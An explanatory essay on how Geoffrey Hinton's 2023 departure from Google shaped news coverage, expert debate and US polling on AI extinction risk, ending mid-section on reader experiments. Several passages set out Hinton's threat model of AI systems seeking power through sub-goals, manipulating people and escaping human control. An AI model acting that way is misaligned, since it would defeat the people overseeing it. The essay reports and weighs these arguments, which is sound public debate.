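# How Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google influenced public debate about AI risk

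## What Hinton said when he left Google, and why people listened

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. In deep learning, large artificial neural networks learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. In May 2023, at 75, Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said that machines might soon be more intelligent than people, and that this created an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. Other researchers had been making that argument for years, but Hinton had helped build the technology and had just resigned from one of the companies developing it.

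The announcement made news around the world, and politicians began to ask for his advice. It is harder to say how much the announcement changed, because so much else happened within twelve months. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, which asked AI labs to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which Hinton signed, and in November the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Any of these could have influenced journalists, voters or ministers without him.

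### Career before 2023

Hinton started work on neural networks as a graduate student at the University of Edinburgh in 1972, as Prakash recounts in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (2023). A neural network is a mathematical model that loosely imitates the brain. It consists of many simple connected units, and it learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections, called weights. Most AI researchers at the time, including Hinton's doctoral supervisor, preferred to write explicit logical rules. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a paper that popularised backpropagation, which developers still use to train AI models. It is an efficient way to calculate how much each weight contributes to an error and so which way to change it.

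Neural networks needed faster computers and more data than were available in the 1980s. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built one that recognised images far better than earlier programs. SiliconANGLE (2023) credits this result with helping to start the industry's current interest in AI. Google bought their company, DNNresearch, for $44 million in 2013, and for the next decade Hinton split his time between Google and the University of Toronto. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Sutskever became chief scientist of OpenAI.

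### The resignation

Hinton gave Google notice in April 2023. On 27 April he spoke by phone with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, but declined to say publicly what they discussed, according to VentureBeat. The news came out on 1 May in a New York Times article by Cade Metz, who wrote that part of Hinton now regretted his life's work.

The same day, Hinton objected on Twitter to Metz's implication that he had left in order to criticise Google. He wrote that he had left to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", in a post reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google*. He added that the company had "acted very responsibly", a remark DW also carried. He was not a whistleblower in the usual sense, since he made no accusation against his employer. He blamed competition. In an interview that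 Lazarus published as *The godfather of AI* (2023), he said Google had held its chatbots back for years while it led the field, but could no longer do so once Microsoft and OpenAI released theirs.

In the same interview, which took place within minutes of the Times story, Hinton called his reasons for leaving "complicated". He was 75 and found technical work harder because he could no longer keep all the details in his head. He wanted to praise Google's conduct and thought the praise would be more credible from outside. He had also noticed that he censored himself, as he believed anyone who works for an organisation does, even when nobody tells them what to say. He put the first reason more simply in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*: "I'm 75, so it's time to retire." The popular account, in which he quit to warn the world, is true but leaves out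 that he was also retiring because of his age.

Popular accounts also exaggerate Hinton's regret. The BBC reported that he regretted his work, and Fortune put it in a headline. But he told Lazarus "I don't really have regrets" and said that working on AI had been a wise decision at the time, when the benefits looked certain and the risks remote. In both the Times and Lazarus interviews, he fell back on the thought that somebody else would have done it anyway.

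### What he warned of

False content was the most immediate danger. Hinton told the Times that tools for generating text and images were becoming so easy to use that the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". Prakash pointed to examples from the preceding weeks, including a fake image of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket and fabricated scenes published by the Republican National Committee, one of which showed a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Hinton also expected AI to remove jobs. He said it took away drudge work and "might take away more than that".

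Hinton also worried about what he called bad actors. When the BBC asked him to elaborate, he imagined a leader such as Vladimir Putin giving robots the ability to create their own sub-goals, or intermediate steps toward a main goal. He described this as a nightmare scenario. Such misuse could lead to a loss of control, because one of the sub-goals might be to get more power.

Hinton also argued that AI systems could seek control without a malicious leader directing them. He reasoned that people will let AI systems set sub-goals because systems that can do so are more efficient. Having more control makes almost any goal easier to achieve, so a capable system would tend to seek it whatever its makers had asked it to do. In his conversation with Lazarus, Hinton compared this to a baby in a highchair who repeatedly drops a spoon so that its mother will pick it up. On 3 May he told a conference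 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that such a system would not need a body. It could learn manipulation from novels and from Machiavelli, and then "get us to pull levers", as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

Hinton also made an evolutionary argument. If several advanced systems could copy themselves, the one that did so most successfully would displace the rest, and being nice to humans might not help it. He could think of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother, and he said that mothers are naturally unable to bear the crying. Lazarus objected that people could unplug a dangerous machine. Hinton jokingly replied with a line adapted from the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

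All of this rests on analogy and on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, as Hinton later acknowledged. "At present it's all just theorizing," he said when he received a medal from University College Dublin. He argued there that governments should make the big AI companies run experiments on how their systems might escape control.

### Why he changed his mind

Before 2023, Hinton worried mainly about particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons and propaganda. He told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". For 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had assumed that the brain was better than artificial networks and that making them more like the brain would improve them.

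PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny, helped shake this belief. So did the relatively small size of language models. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections. Language models have far fewer, yet Hinton told the MIT conference that they contained a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. If a smaller network can hold more knowledge, its method of learning may be better than the brain's. Hinton's own research also suggested this. In his last years at Google he had tried to design learning methods that a brain could plausibly run, and they fell further behind backpropagation as the networks grew.

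The argument he repeated most often was that identical copies of a digital network can share what they learn. A network's knowledge is stored in its weights, which are numbers, so many computers can run the same network. Each copy can study different data and work out how its weights should change. The computers then average those changes and apply the result to every copy, so each benefits from what the others have seen. Hinton told the BBC that it was as if 10,000 people automatically knew whatever any one of them had learned. People cannot do this because no two brains are wired the same way, so one person has to put knowledge into words and another has to reconstruct it slowly. Digital knowledge also survives the loss of any particular computer.

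Developers train large models by sharing changes between copies. This helps explain how a model can store more facts than any person knows, but it does not show that the model will reason better than a person. In May 2023, Hinton said that GPT-4 far exceeded people in general knowledge but was not as good at reasoning. He expected the gap to close because progress had been so fast, but that forecast does not follow from the copying argument.

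Hinton's forecast had changed sharply. He had once thought that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to the Times, as quoted by Neowin. By the time he left, he was saying "maybe 20 years, maybe five years". "I have suddenly switched my views," he told MIT Technology Review, in an interview reported by Fortune (2023). In *WE MIGHT BE DOOMED, BUT IT’S NOT A NEW IDEA*, Lofthouse (2024) reports from Hinton's February 2024 lecture at Oxford that he had begun 2023 believing the threat was several decades away.

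### How likely he thought extinction was

In his interviews of May 2023, Hinton did not use the 10 to 20% estimate of the chance of human extinction that writers often attribute to him and often attach to his departure. In March, while he was still at Google, he had laughed in an interview with CBS and put the chance somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", before settling on "not inconceivable"; the exchange is in the transcript *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. On 1 May he told Lazarus that he did not want to give a number. When Lazarus pressed him, he said 50%, a figure that mostly reflected how little he thought anyone knew. In what he called a sloppy summary of Blaise Pascal, he said that someone who faces two alternatives and understands very little about them should treat them as equally likely.

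The range of 10 to 20% appears to date from June 2024, when METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a question-and-answer session with Hinton. He said he personally thought the risk was above 50%, but lowered his estimate to 10 to 20% to take account of people he knew who thought it was lower. In December 2024 he first applied the range to a specific period, the next three decades.

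Later accounts tend to give only one of Hinton's two estimates, either his personal view or the version he adjusted for other people's opinions. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book about extinction risk, gives the figure above 50%, while Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the lower range. *List of p(doom) values*, from the campaign group PauseAI, includes "Kinda 50-50" and an earlier mention of 10%, but dates neither. Differences between these numbers don't necessarily show that Hinton grew more or less worried over time, since his personal view and his adjusted estimate are different quantities.

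### Why the resignation persuaded people, and where it fell short

Few newspaper readers could assess a claim about weights or sub-goals, but they could assess the man making it, and people will listen to someone who has already been right against the consensus. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Joshua Rothman, who profiled Hinton for the New Yorker, said Hinton was important because he had kept working on neural networks when nobody thought they would succeed, had turned out to be right, and was now scared.

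He was also warning about his own work. People have good reason to think well of what they have spent fifty years building, so his warning was harder to put down to rivalry or ignorance than an outsider's. He had also visibly given up his job to make it. Matt Clifford, who chaired a British government research agency and was speaking in a personal capacity, told the BBC that the announcement "underlines the rate at which AI capabilities are accelerating". Clifford was treating the resignation as evidence about the technology, though strictly it was evidence about Hinton's opinion of it. Hinton understood that leaving gave his words more weight, and he used this in Google's favour, as his remark about more credible praise shows.

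Hinton gave up less by leaving Google than it seemed. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* notes that the job was part-time, and he was at an age when most people have already retired. A researcher in mid-career would have given up much more. His expertise in how neural networks learn was relevant to whether they will overtake people, but less relevant to what they would do afterwards, and others with the same expertise disagreed with him. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, considered extinction by AI less likely than extinction by an asteroid. Fortune (2023) observed that week that the scientists who had built the foundations of AI did not agree on what the dangers were or how to prevent them.

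Hinton had little to suggest about how to prevent the dangers he described. He told the BBC that he was an expert on the science, not on policy. He had not signed the pause letter, and thought a pause had no chance because China would not join. His statements that week are hard to combine into one position. He told the Times that companies should not scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it. But he told the BBC, "I don't think we should stop developing this stuff", because he expected far more benefit than harm in the short term. At MIT he said that stopping might be rational, but that it was naive to expect it while companies and countries competed. Daniel quotes him in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (2023) as saying, "It's not at all clear what you should do."

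Hinton's one reason for hope was that countries had a reason to cooperate to prevent an AI takeover, since it would be bad for all of them. In May 2023 he asked people to get together and think hard about whether there was a solution, which gave those he had convinced nothing specific to demand of a company or a government. He later made more specific proposals, including having many more researchers work on control and, by the end of 2024, regulation to force companies to do more safety research.

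## News coverage, and the dispute over which AI risks deserve attention

By the time Hinton left Google, newspapers had been reporting on the dangers of AI for weeks. His resignation came between two public statements with many signatories, and journalists often treated all three as one story.

### Eleven weeks in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. British newspapers often covered such launches by explaining what the software did. In *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, Roe and Perkins (2023) sorted 671 British headlines about AI from January to May by theme. They classed 26% as explanation and product news, including a Times headline about an upgrade that would let ChatGPT turn words into video.

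The pause letter is dated 22 March, and the New York Times and the Guardian reported on it a week later. More than 1,000 researchers and technologists signed it at first, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Besides the six-month pause, they asked for independent audits and public money for safety research. The letter listed several dangers, including propaganda and job losses, but some newspapers focused on the worst one. On 29 March the Daily Mail asked whether AI could destroy humanity, in an article that called Musk and Wozniak "tech world luminaries". Horváthová (2025) analyses the article in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation on how British newspapers covered existential risk.

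Hinton spoke on 1 May, alone and without a list of demands. Reporters focused on his biography, presenting him as the "godfather of AI" who now feared what he had helped to make, and used the pause letter as context. Fortune (2023) followed his remarks with a discussion of the letter under the heading "Wider concern". A second Fortune article two days later also went from his remarks to the letter, and described Hinton as "not alone in his concerns".

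The extinction statement followed on 30 May. Its one sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and proposed no particular measure. Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The Independent's headline, "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn", turned a claim about priorities into one about the size of the risk. Other newspapers asked whether the executives had signed for publicity, or to shape regulation in their own favour.

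### One person instead of a list

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at MIT, sent 143 emails to early signatories of the pause letter and heard from 37 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Most had signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. The sample is small and self-selected, but it suggests a good deal of disagreement among the signatories that a list of signatures does not show.

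Struckman and Kupiec also observed that "almost no attention" had gone to most of the signatories. The public knew the views of only a few, such as Musk, an entrepreneur, and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which had written the letter. Hinton had done the underlying research and had no part in the letter, and reporters could ask him what he meant.

News organisations tend to return to the same few experts. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites earlier research on Britain and the United States in which the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. It also cites a sample of 3,098 articles, of which Cade Metz, who broke the news of Hinton's resignation, had written more than 200. Hinton was already famous and gave his story to one of the most prolific reporters on the subject, advantages that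 an unknown engineer with the same worries could not have counted on.

Hinton was a new kind of figure in this debate. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched British newspapers for articles that mentioned both subjects and found about 200, the earliest from 2007. Before 2023, the most prominent people in them were mostly philosophers, physicists and entrepreneurs: Nick Bostrom, Martin Rees, Stephen Hawking and Musk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell appeared less often. Nerlich calls Hinton "a new player" and links his arrival to his resignation from Google.

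The story soon reached people who do not follow technology news. At a conference in Beverly Hills in May, the rapper Snoop Dogg recalled hearing "the old dude that created AI" say that it was not safe, and asked whether he was in a movie. Hinton told NPR that the clip made him laugh, as Allyn reports in *"The godfather of AI" warns of AI possibly outperforming humans*. Snoop Dogg did not name Hinton and reduced his argument to the idea that AIs have "got their own minds", but he remembered that the technology's creator had called it dangerous.

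### The same warning in March

Hinton made his "not inconceivable" remark about extinction in an interview that CBS (2023) broadcast on 25 March, while he still worked for Google. The network put it online as *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" talks impact and potential of new AI*, with a summary that described a conversation about the past, present and future of AI and did not mention danger. Some news articles picked up the remark, but there was far less coverage than in May. After Hinton resigned, CBS returned to the same interview under the headline *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google to talk about the tech's potential dangers* (2023).

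This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on Hinton's departure, and it suggests that resigning made his warning more newsworthy. But other things changed between March and May. CBS recorded the interview on 1 March, according to a description reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2023), two weeks before the release of GPT-4. When the interview aired, the big newspapers had not yet reported on the pause letter. By May, editors could cover Hinton as part of a continuing story.

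Hinton's message had also become stronger, which would have made it more newsworthy even without his resignation. In March he had laughed at the question about extinction, but in May he asked of machines more intelligent than people, "How do we survive that?"

### What researchers have measured

Several researchers have counted and classified the 2023 coverage, but none has isolated the effect of Hinton's departure. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that large-scale research on how people discuss AI is still fairly scarce.

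Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that 18 popular English-language news sites published in the six months before and the six months after the launch of ChatGPT. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it. The researchers used software to label the kind of situation that each sentence about AI described. Warnings tripled as a share of these labels, and the share of articles with any language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences and found that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the launch and about two thirds of those from after it.

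Much of that increase came from fraud and other specific abuses, although vague or unspecified threats also roughly doubled. The researchers do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change. They also cannot isolate Hinton's effect, because he resigned in the last month of a six-month period that included GPT-4's release and both public statements. They left out the New York Times, which first reported his resignation, because it requires a subscription.

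Roe and Perkins give monthly totals for Britain, which allow a rough check.

| Month in 2023 | Headlines about AI | Main event |
|---|---|---|
| January | 38 | |
| February | 133 | |
| March | 127 | GPT-4 and the pause letter |
| April | 178 | |
| May | 195 | Hinton's departure and the extinction statement |

The number of headlines rose by about 40% from March to April, after the pause letter, but by only about 10% from April to May. The biggest increase came in February, before any of these events. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also testified to the US Senate in May, so Hinton's departure did not cause all of that month's increase. Any effect he had was probably more on the content of the coverage than on its volume. Roe and Perkins placed 37% of the headlines under "impending danger", but they did not break the themes down by month, and the category includes threats to jobs as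 well as to human survival.

Horváthová searched more narrowly, for British articles on existential risk in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. She found 423, with a peak in May, and judged 196 relevant. Most of these mentioned existential risk only in passing. In the five she read closely, journalists often cited Musk, Altman and Hinton, and tended to quote an influential person on extinction and then change the subject. Five articles are too few to represent the British press, and Horváthová says openly that she opposes the focus on distant dangers. Still, her description fits Snoop Dogg's version of the story, in which the speaker mattered more than the argument.

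### The critics

Some of Hinton's sharpest critics had clashed with Google before he left. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, lost her job there in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Meredith Whittaker helped organise a staff walkout in 2018 and left the following year. In May 2023 Whittaker complained that Hinton had not supported such colleagues while he was still at Google, when his support would have counted. When CNN asked him about this, Hinton replied that it was easier to speak out after leaving, and that their concerns were different from his and less existentially serious, a ranking his critics rejected.

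Some critics wanted attention for harms that AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, false information and the loss of privacy. Whittaker called the talk of extinction "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that distracted from the problems regulation needed to solve. At a conference in June 2023, Gebru questioned the credibility of people who had promoted and funded AI before warning of its dangers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) discuss her remarks in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*.

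Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the risk itself. He argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers would give future systems goals that keep them under control. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in a 2024 interview, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, that she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. Hinton answered such objections with his argument about sub-goals, which does not depend on any desire to dominate. The disagreement therefore comes down to whether engineers can specify goals well enough, and correct a system that has misunderstood them. Neither man could settle that question by example in 2023, because no machine was yet more intelligent than its makers.

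Other critics accused those who warned of extinction of promoting the technology. In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature* argued that stories of doom make AI look immensely powerful, encourage countries to race for it, and let a small group of executives dominate the discussion of regulation. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, objects to the editorial's attempt to set aside the question of extinction. The accusation of promotion fits executives who signed the extinction statement while raising money for their companies better than it fits Hinton, who had just left Google. But investors could take his warning as a sign of how much the technology would be worth.

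Companies had reasons to play down the risk of extinction too. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, also urged people to concentrate on current problems and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Talk of doom did not dominate the press. Nielsen reviews the research in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* and concludes that most coverage of AI has been positive and led by industry, though much of that research predates ChatGPT. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, a later analysis of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil up to September 2023, found more tension and uncertainty than simple hype.

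Hinton himself separated present and future risks less sharply than the people arguing about him did. He told Allyn that the danger "isn't just a science fiction problem". In the same interview he worried about disinformation campaigns that could interfere with elections, which his critics would have counted as a present harm. He had also warned about fake images and lost jobs on the day the news broke.

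### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms is partly about cause and effect, so researchers can test it. Swoboda and colleagues break it into steps: such talk increases investment and gives technology executives more influence over policy, which draws attention away from current harms. They find little evidence for the first step. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. The researchers are not neutral in this dispute, because one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They also repeat the mistaken story that Hinton left mainly to criticise Google.

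*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

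Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias, false information and job losses. All groups considered the immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The one hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion should not be "either-or".

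The experiments are good evidence that a reader can worry about both kinds of risk. But they measured opinions right after people read a few headlines, and Gebru and Whittaker also complained about whom journalists interview and what legislators spend their time on. Coverage of one risk could still displace coverage of another because news space is limited. There is less evidence on this point, but what exists does not suggest that present harms disappeared from view. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers 12,385 articles on AI risks from six countries, and the most common category was socioeconomic and environmental risk. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The foundation's previous grant to the group, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years.

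### Why a later resignation spread further

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost all mental tasks. His post on X had more than 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, which warned that "the world is in peril", had about 1 million in 48 hours.

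No comparable count exists for Hinton. He announced his departure through a newspaper, and his Twitter post that day was a correction about Google, so its views would not measure the same thing. Lichtenberg also gives no time period for Leike's total, and at one point he treats Coxon's 100 million views as 100 million accounts, although one person can view a post several times. Fortune's journalists used generative AI for research on the article, and an editor checked it, but it still links Hinton's later estimate of 10 to 20% to his departure. Even so, the gap between Coxon and the others is too large for moderate errors in the counts to close.

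Lichtenberg argues that Coxon's timing was better than Hinton's. In May 2023 people were mostly astonished by AI, and data centres were not yet a political issue, so Hinton could not draw on an existing public backlash. By September 2026 opposition to data centres was widespread, and governors of both parties had moved to pause or restrict construction. Coxon also had public support from people who still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Politicians responded within about two days.

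This explanation is plausible but incomplete. People can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills without fearing extinction, and Lichtenberg does not show that the people who opposed data centres also shared Coxon's post. He dates the turn in opinion on data centres to February and March 2026, when Sharma's resignation drew much less attention.

Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, based on what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. Chance can start the process, for example when an influential account shares a post early. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he had a better argument than Hinton.

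## Public opinion before and after the departure

Polls show little sign that Hinton's departure made Americans more afraid of extinction. Concern was already widespread in April 2023, and answers had barely changed when pollsters later repeated questions about extinction or everyday worry. General unease about AI grew that year, but GPT-4 and both public statements also came out during the period measured. Almost all of this polling is American.

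### Opinion in April 2023

On 3 April, four weeks before news of Hinton's resignation, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in total. In the same survey, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 13% opposed it.

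The order of the questions might have inflated the 46%, because people had just read about the pause letter and its fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". So YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April. It asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction before mentioning a pause, and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. The total was again 46%. Support for a pause was lower, at 61%, among those who saw the original wording. Two YouGov polls about a week apart could therefore differ by eight points on a question with the same wording while Hinton was still at Google.

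Many of the 46% may not have thought much about the subject. In the second poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, 53% about a pandemic and 52% about climate change. Only 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than were concerned about extinction by AI specifically. That is hard to explain if respondents had thought the questions through, and YouGov concluded that people express more concern when a pollster names a specific cause.

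*US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports a poll of 2,444 US adults that the think tank Rethink Priorities ran on 14 April, partly to measure active worry about AI. In the poll, 72% said they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. About 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction, against 42% for nuclear war. After reading a short argument from each side, 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it.

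### Polls taken afterwards

Ipsos polled 4,415 US adults for Reuters on 9–15 May, just after Hinton's interviews. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) reported that 61% believed AI posed risks to humanity and 22% disagreed. The 61% is not directly comparable with YouGov's 46% from six weeks earlier, because someone can agree that AI poses risks to humanity without being concerned that it will kill everyone. Reuters gave no earlier result for its own question, so its poll does not show whether concern had risen. The article mentions ChatGPT, Sam Altman and the pause letter, but not Hinton.

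The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement four weeks after Hinton left, so pollsters could not measure agreement with it before his departure. Rethink Priorities put the statement to 2,407 adults on 2–3 June and estimated that 59% of the public agreed with it and 26% disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% agreed when YouGov put it to 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute in July. The 11-point difference may not reflect a change in opinion, because one poll covered all adults and the other only voters, and they drew on different panels. AI Impacts, a research group, also points out in its comparison of such polls that the AI Policy Institute campaigns for caution about AI.

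Three pollsters did ask the same question before and after 1 May.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (3 April 2023) | 43% (20 November 2023) |
| Worry about AI in daily life only a little or not at all (Rethink Priorities) | 71% (14 April 2023) | 68% (2–3 June 2023) |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 38% (12–18 December 2022) | 52% (31 July–6 August 2023) |

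Rethink Priorities' two polls are the best test because they were only seven weeks apart. (Its June report gives the April figure as 71%, a point lower than the original estimate.) Worry rose very slightly. A randomly chosen American in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one chosen in April, where 50% would mean no difference. Those seven weeks included Hinton's resignation, Altman's Senate testimony and the extinction statement. Unless something else was reassuring people at the same time, these events together had very little effect on how much people worried day to day.

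YouGov's comparison is weaker, because concern could have risen in May and faded by November. YouGov surveyed 1,989 adults in November, and a three-point fall is too small to be good evidence of a change. Later polls make a lasting rise even less likely. Concern about extinction was 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov then measured 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025, both below the April 2023 level.

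Only Pew found a large change. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, based on a survey of 11,201 adults, reported that the share who were more concerned than excited about AI was 14 points higher than in December. Alec Tyson of Pew called this "a notable shift in public opinion" in an interview with TechNewsWorld. The rise came mostly from people who had been equally concerned and excited, a group that shrank from 46% to 36%. The increase has lasted, with Pew Research Center (2026) reporting shares of 51% for 2024, 50% for 2025 and 52% for June 2026.

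Pew asked about the increased use of AI in daily life, so people could have been thinking of their jobs or their privacy. In the same survey, 53% said that AI did more to hurt than to help people keep their personal information private. The share who were mostly concerned rose from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot about AI, and from 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little, so greater awareness of AI does not fully explain the growth in concern.

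### The problem of attribution

Pew's surveys were more than seven months apart. The 14-point difference between them includes the effects of everything that happened in that time, such as the release of GPT-4 and the extinction statement, and of any trend already under way. It is impossible to tell from Pew's data how much of the difference was due to Hinton.

The events also influenced one another. Someone who had read about Hinton in early May may have paid more attention to the extinction statement at the end of the month, partly because he had signed it. Even with perfect data, it may be impossible to attribute a separate share of the change to him.

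To isolate the effect of Hinton's departure, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question every few days before and after 1 May. A sudden change that week, before other news arrived, would have been good evidence of an effect. Asking people whether they had heard of Hinton would have helped less, since those who follow technology news probably already differed from everyone else.

Opinion also seems to have been shifting already. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 55% of Americans wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Elsey and Moss asked a very similar question in April and estimated support at 70%. The two polls used different samples, so the real change may have been smaller, but Hinton's resignation cannot explain any of it because both polls came before he resigned.

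### Awareness of the extinction argument

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, has run the longest series of surveys on whether people connect AI with extinction. Its researchers ask people to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, in order of probability. They count anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware, but not someone who writes only "technology". The participants are US adults who speak fluent English, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Rethink Priorities notes that an open question like this prevents people from picking a risk they had never considered.

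US public awareness of existential risk from AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. It reached 34% in 2026, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The organisation gives a sample of 300 for the series, although its report on the April 2023 round describes 350 participants.

Hinton resigned between the second and third surveys. Awareness rose by only three points in the year between those surveys, the smallest increase in the series, and with samples of this size the rise could be due to chance alone. It had risen by five points in the four months before the second survey. The Existential Risk Observatory suggested that news coverage of ChatGPT had caused that earlier rise, and at least 80% of the participants in each group had heard of the chatbot.

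The series cannot rule out an effect, because it measures something narrower than its name suggests. People who had read about Hinton's warning but considered nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change more likely would count as unaware. Readers of an Existential Risk Observatory post on the 24% result raised this objection, and the author accepted it but doubted that it made much difference.

The post also calls the method rough. Some participants don't take the questions seriously and others contradict themselves, so it puts little weight on the 34% itself and more on the upward trend. It tentatively attributes the latest rise to two things that have little to do with Hinton's resignation three years earlier: faster progress in AI, and what it calls the "rogue AI summer", together with the media attention that received.

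People who believe AI could cause human extinction still tend to rank it low among their concerns. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Similarly, Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that people expressed concern when asked about extinction but seldom worried about AI from day to day.

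### Experiments with readers

Experiments avoid part of the attribution problem, because researchers decide what people read and can question them immediately afterwards. In an early test in April 2023, before Hinton resigned, the Existential Risk Observatory showed seven articles and videos about AI risk to groups of 50 people each. One was a Fox News article with the headline that an AI "godfather" thought it "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. Hinton had made the remark in the CBS interview in March.

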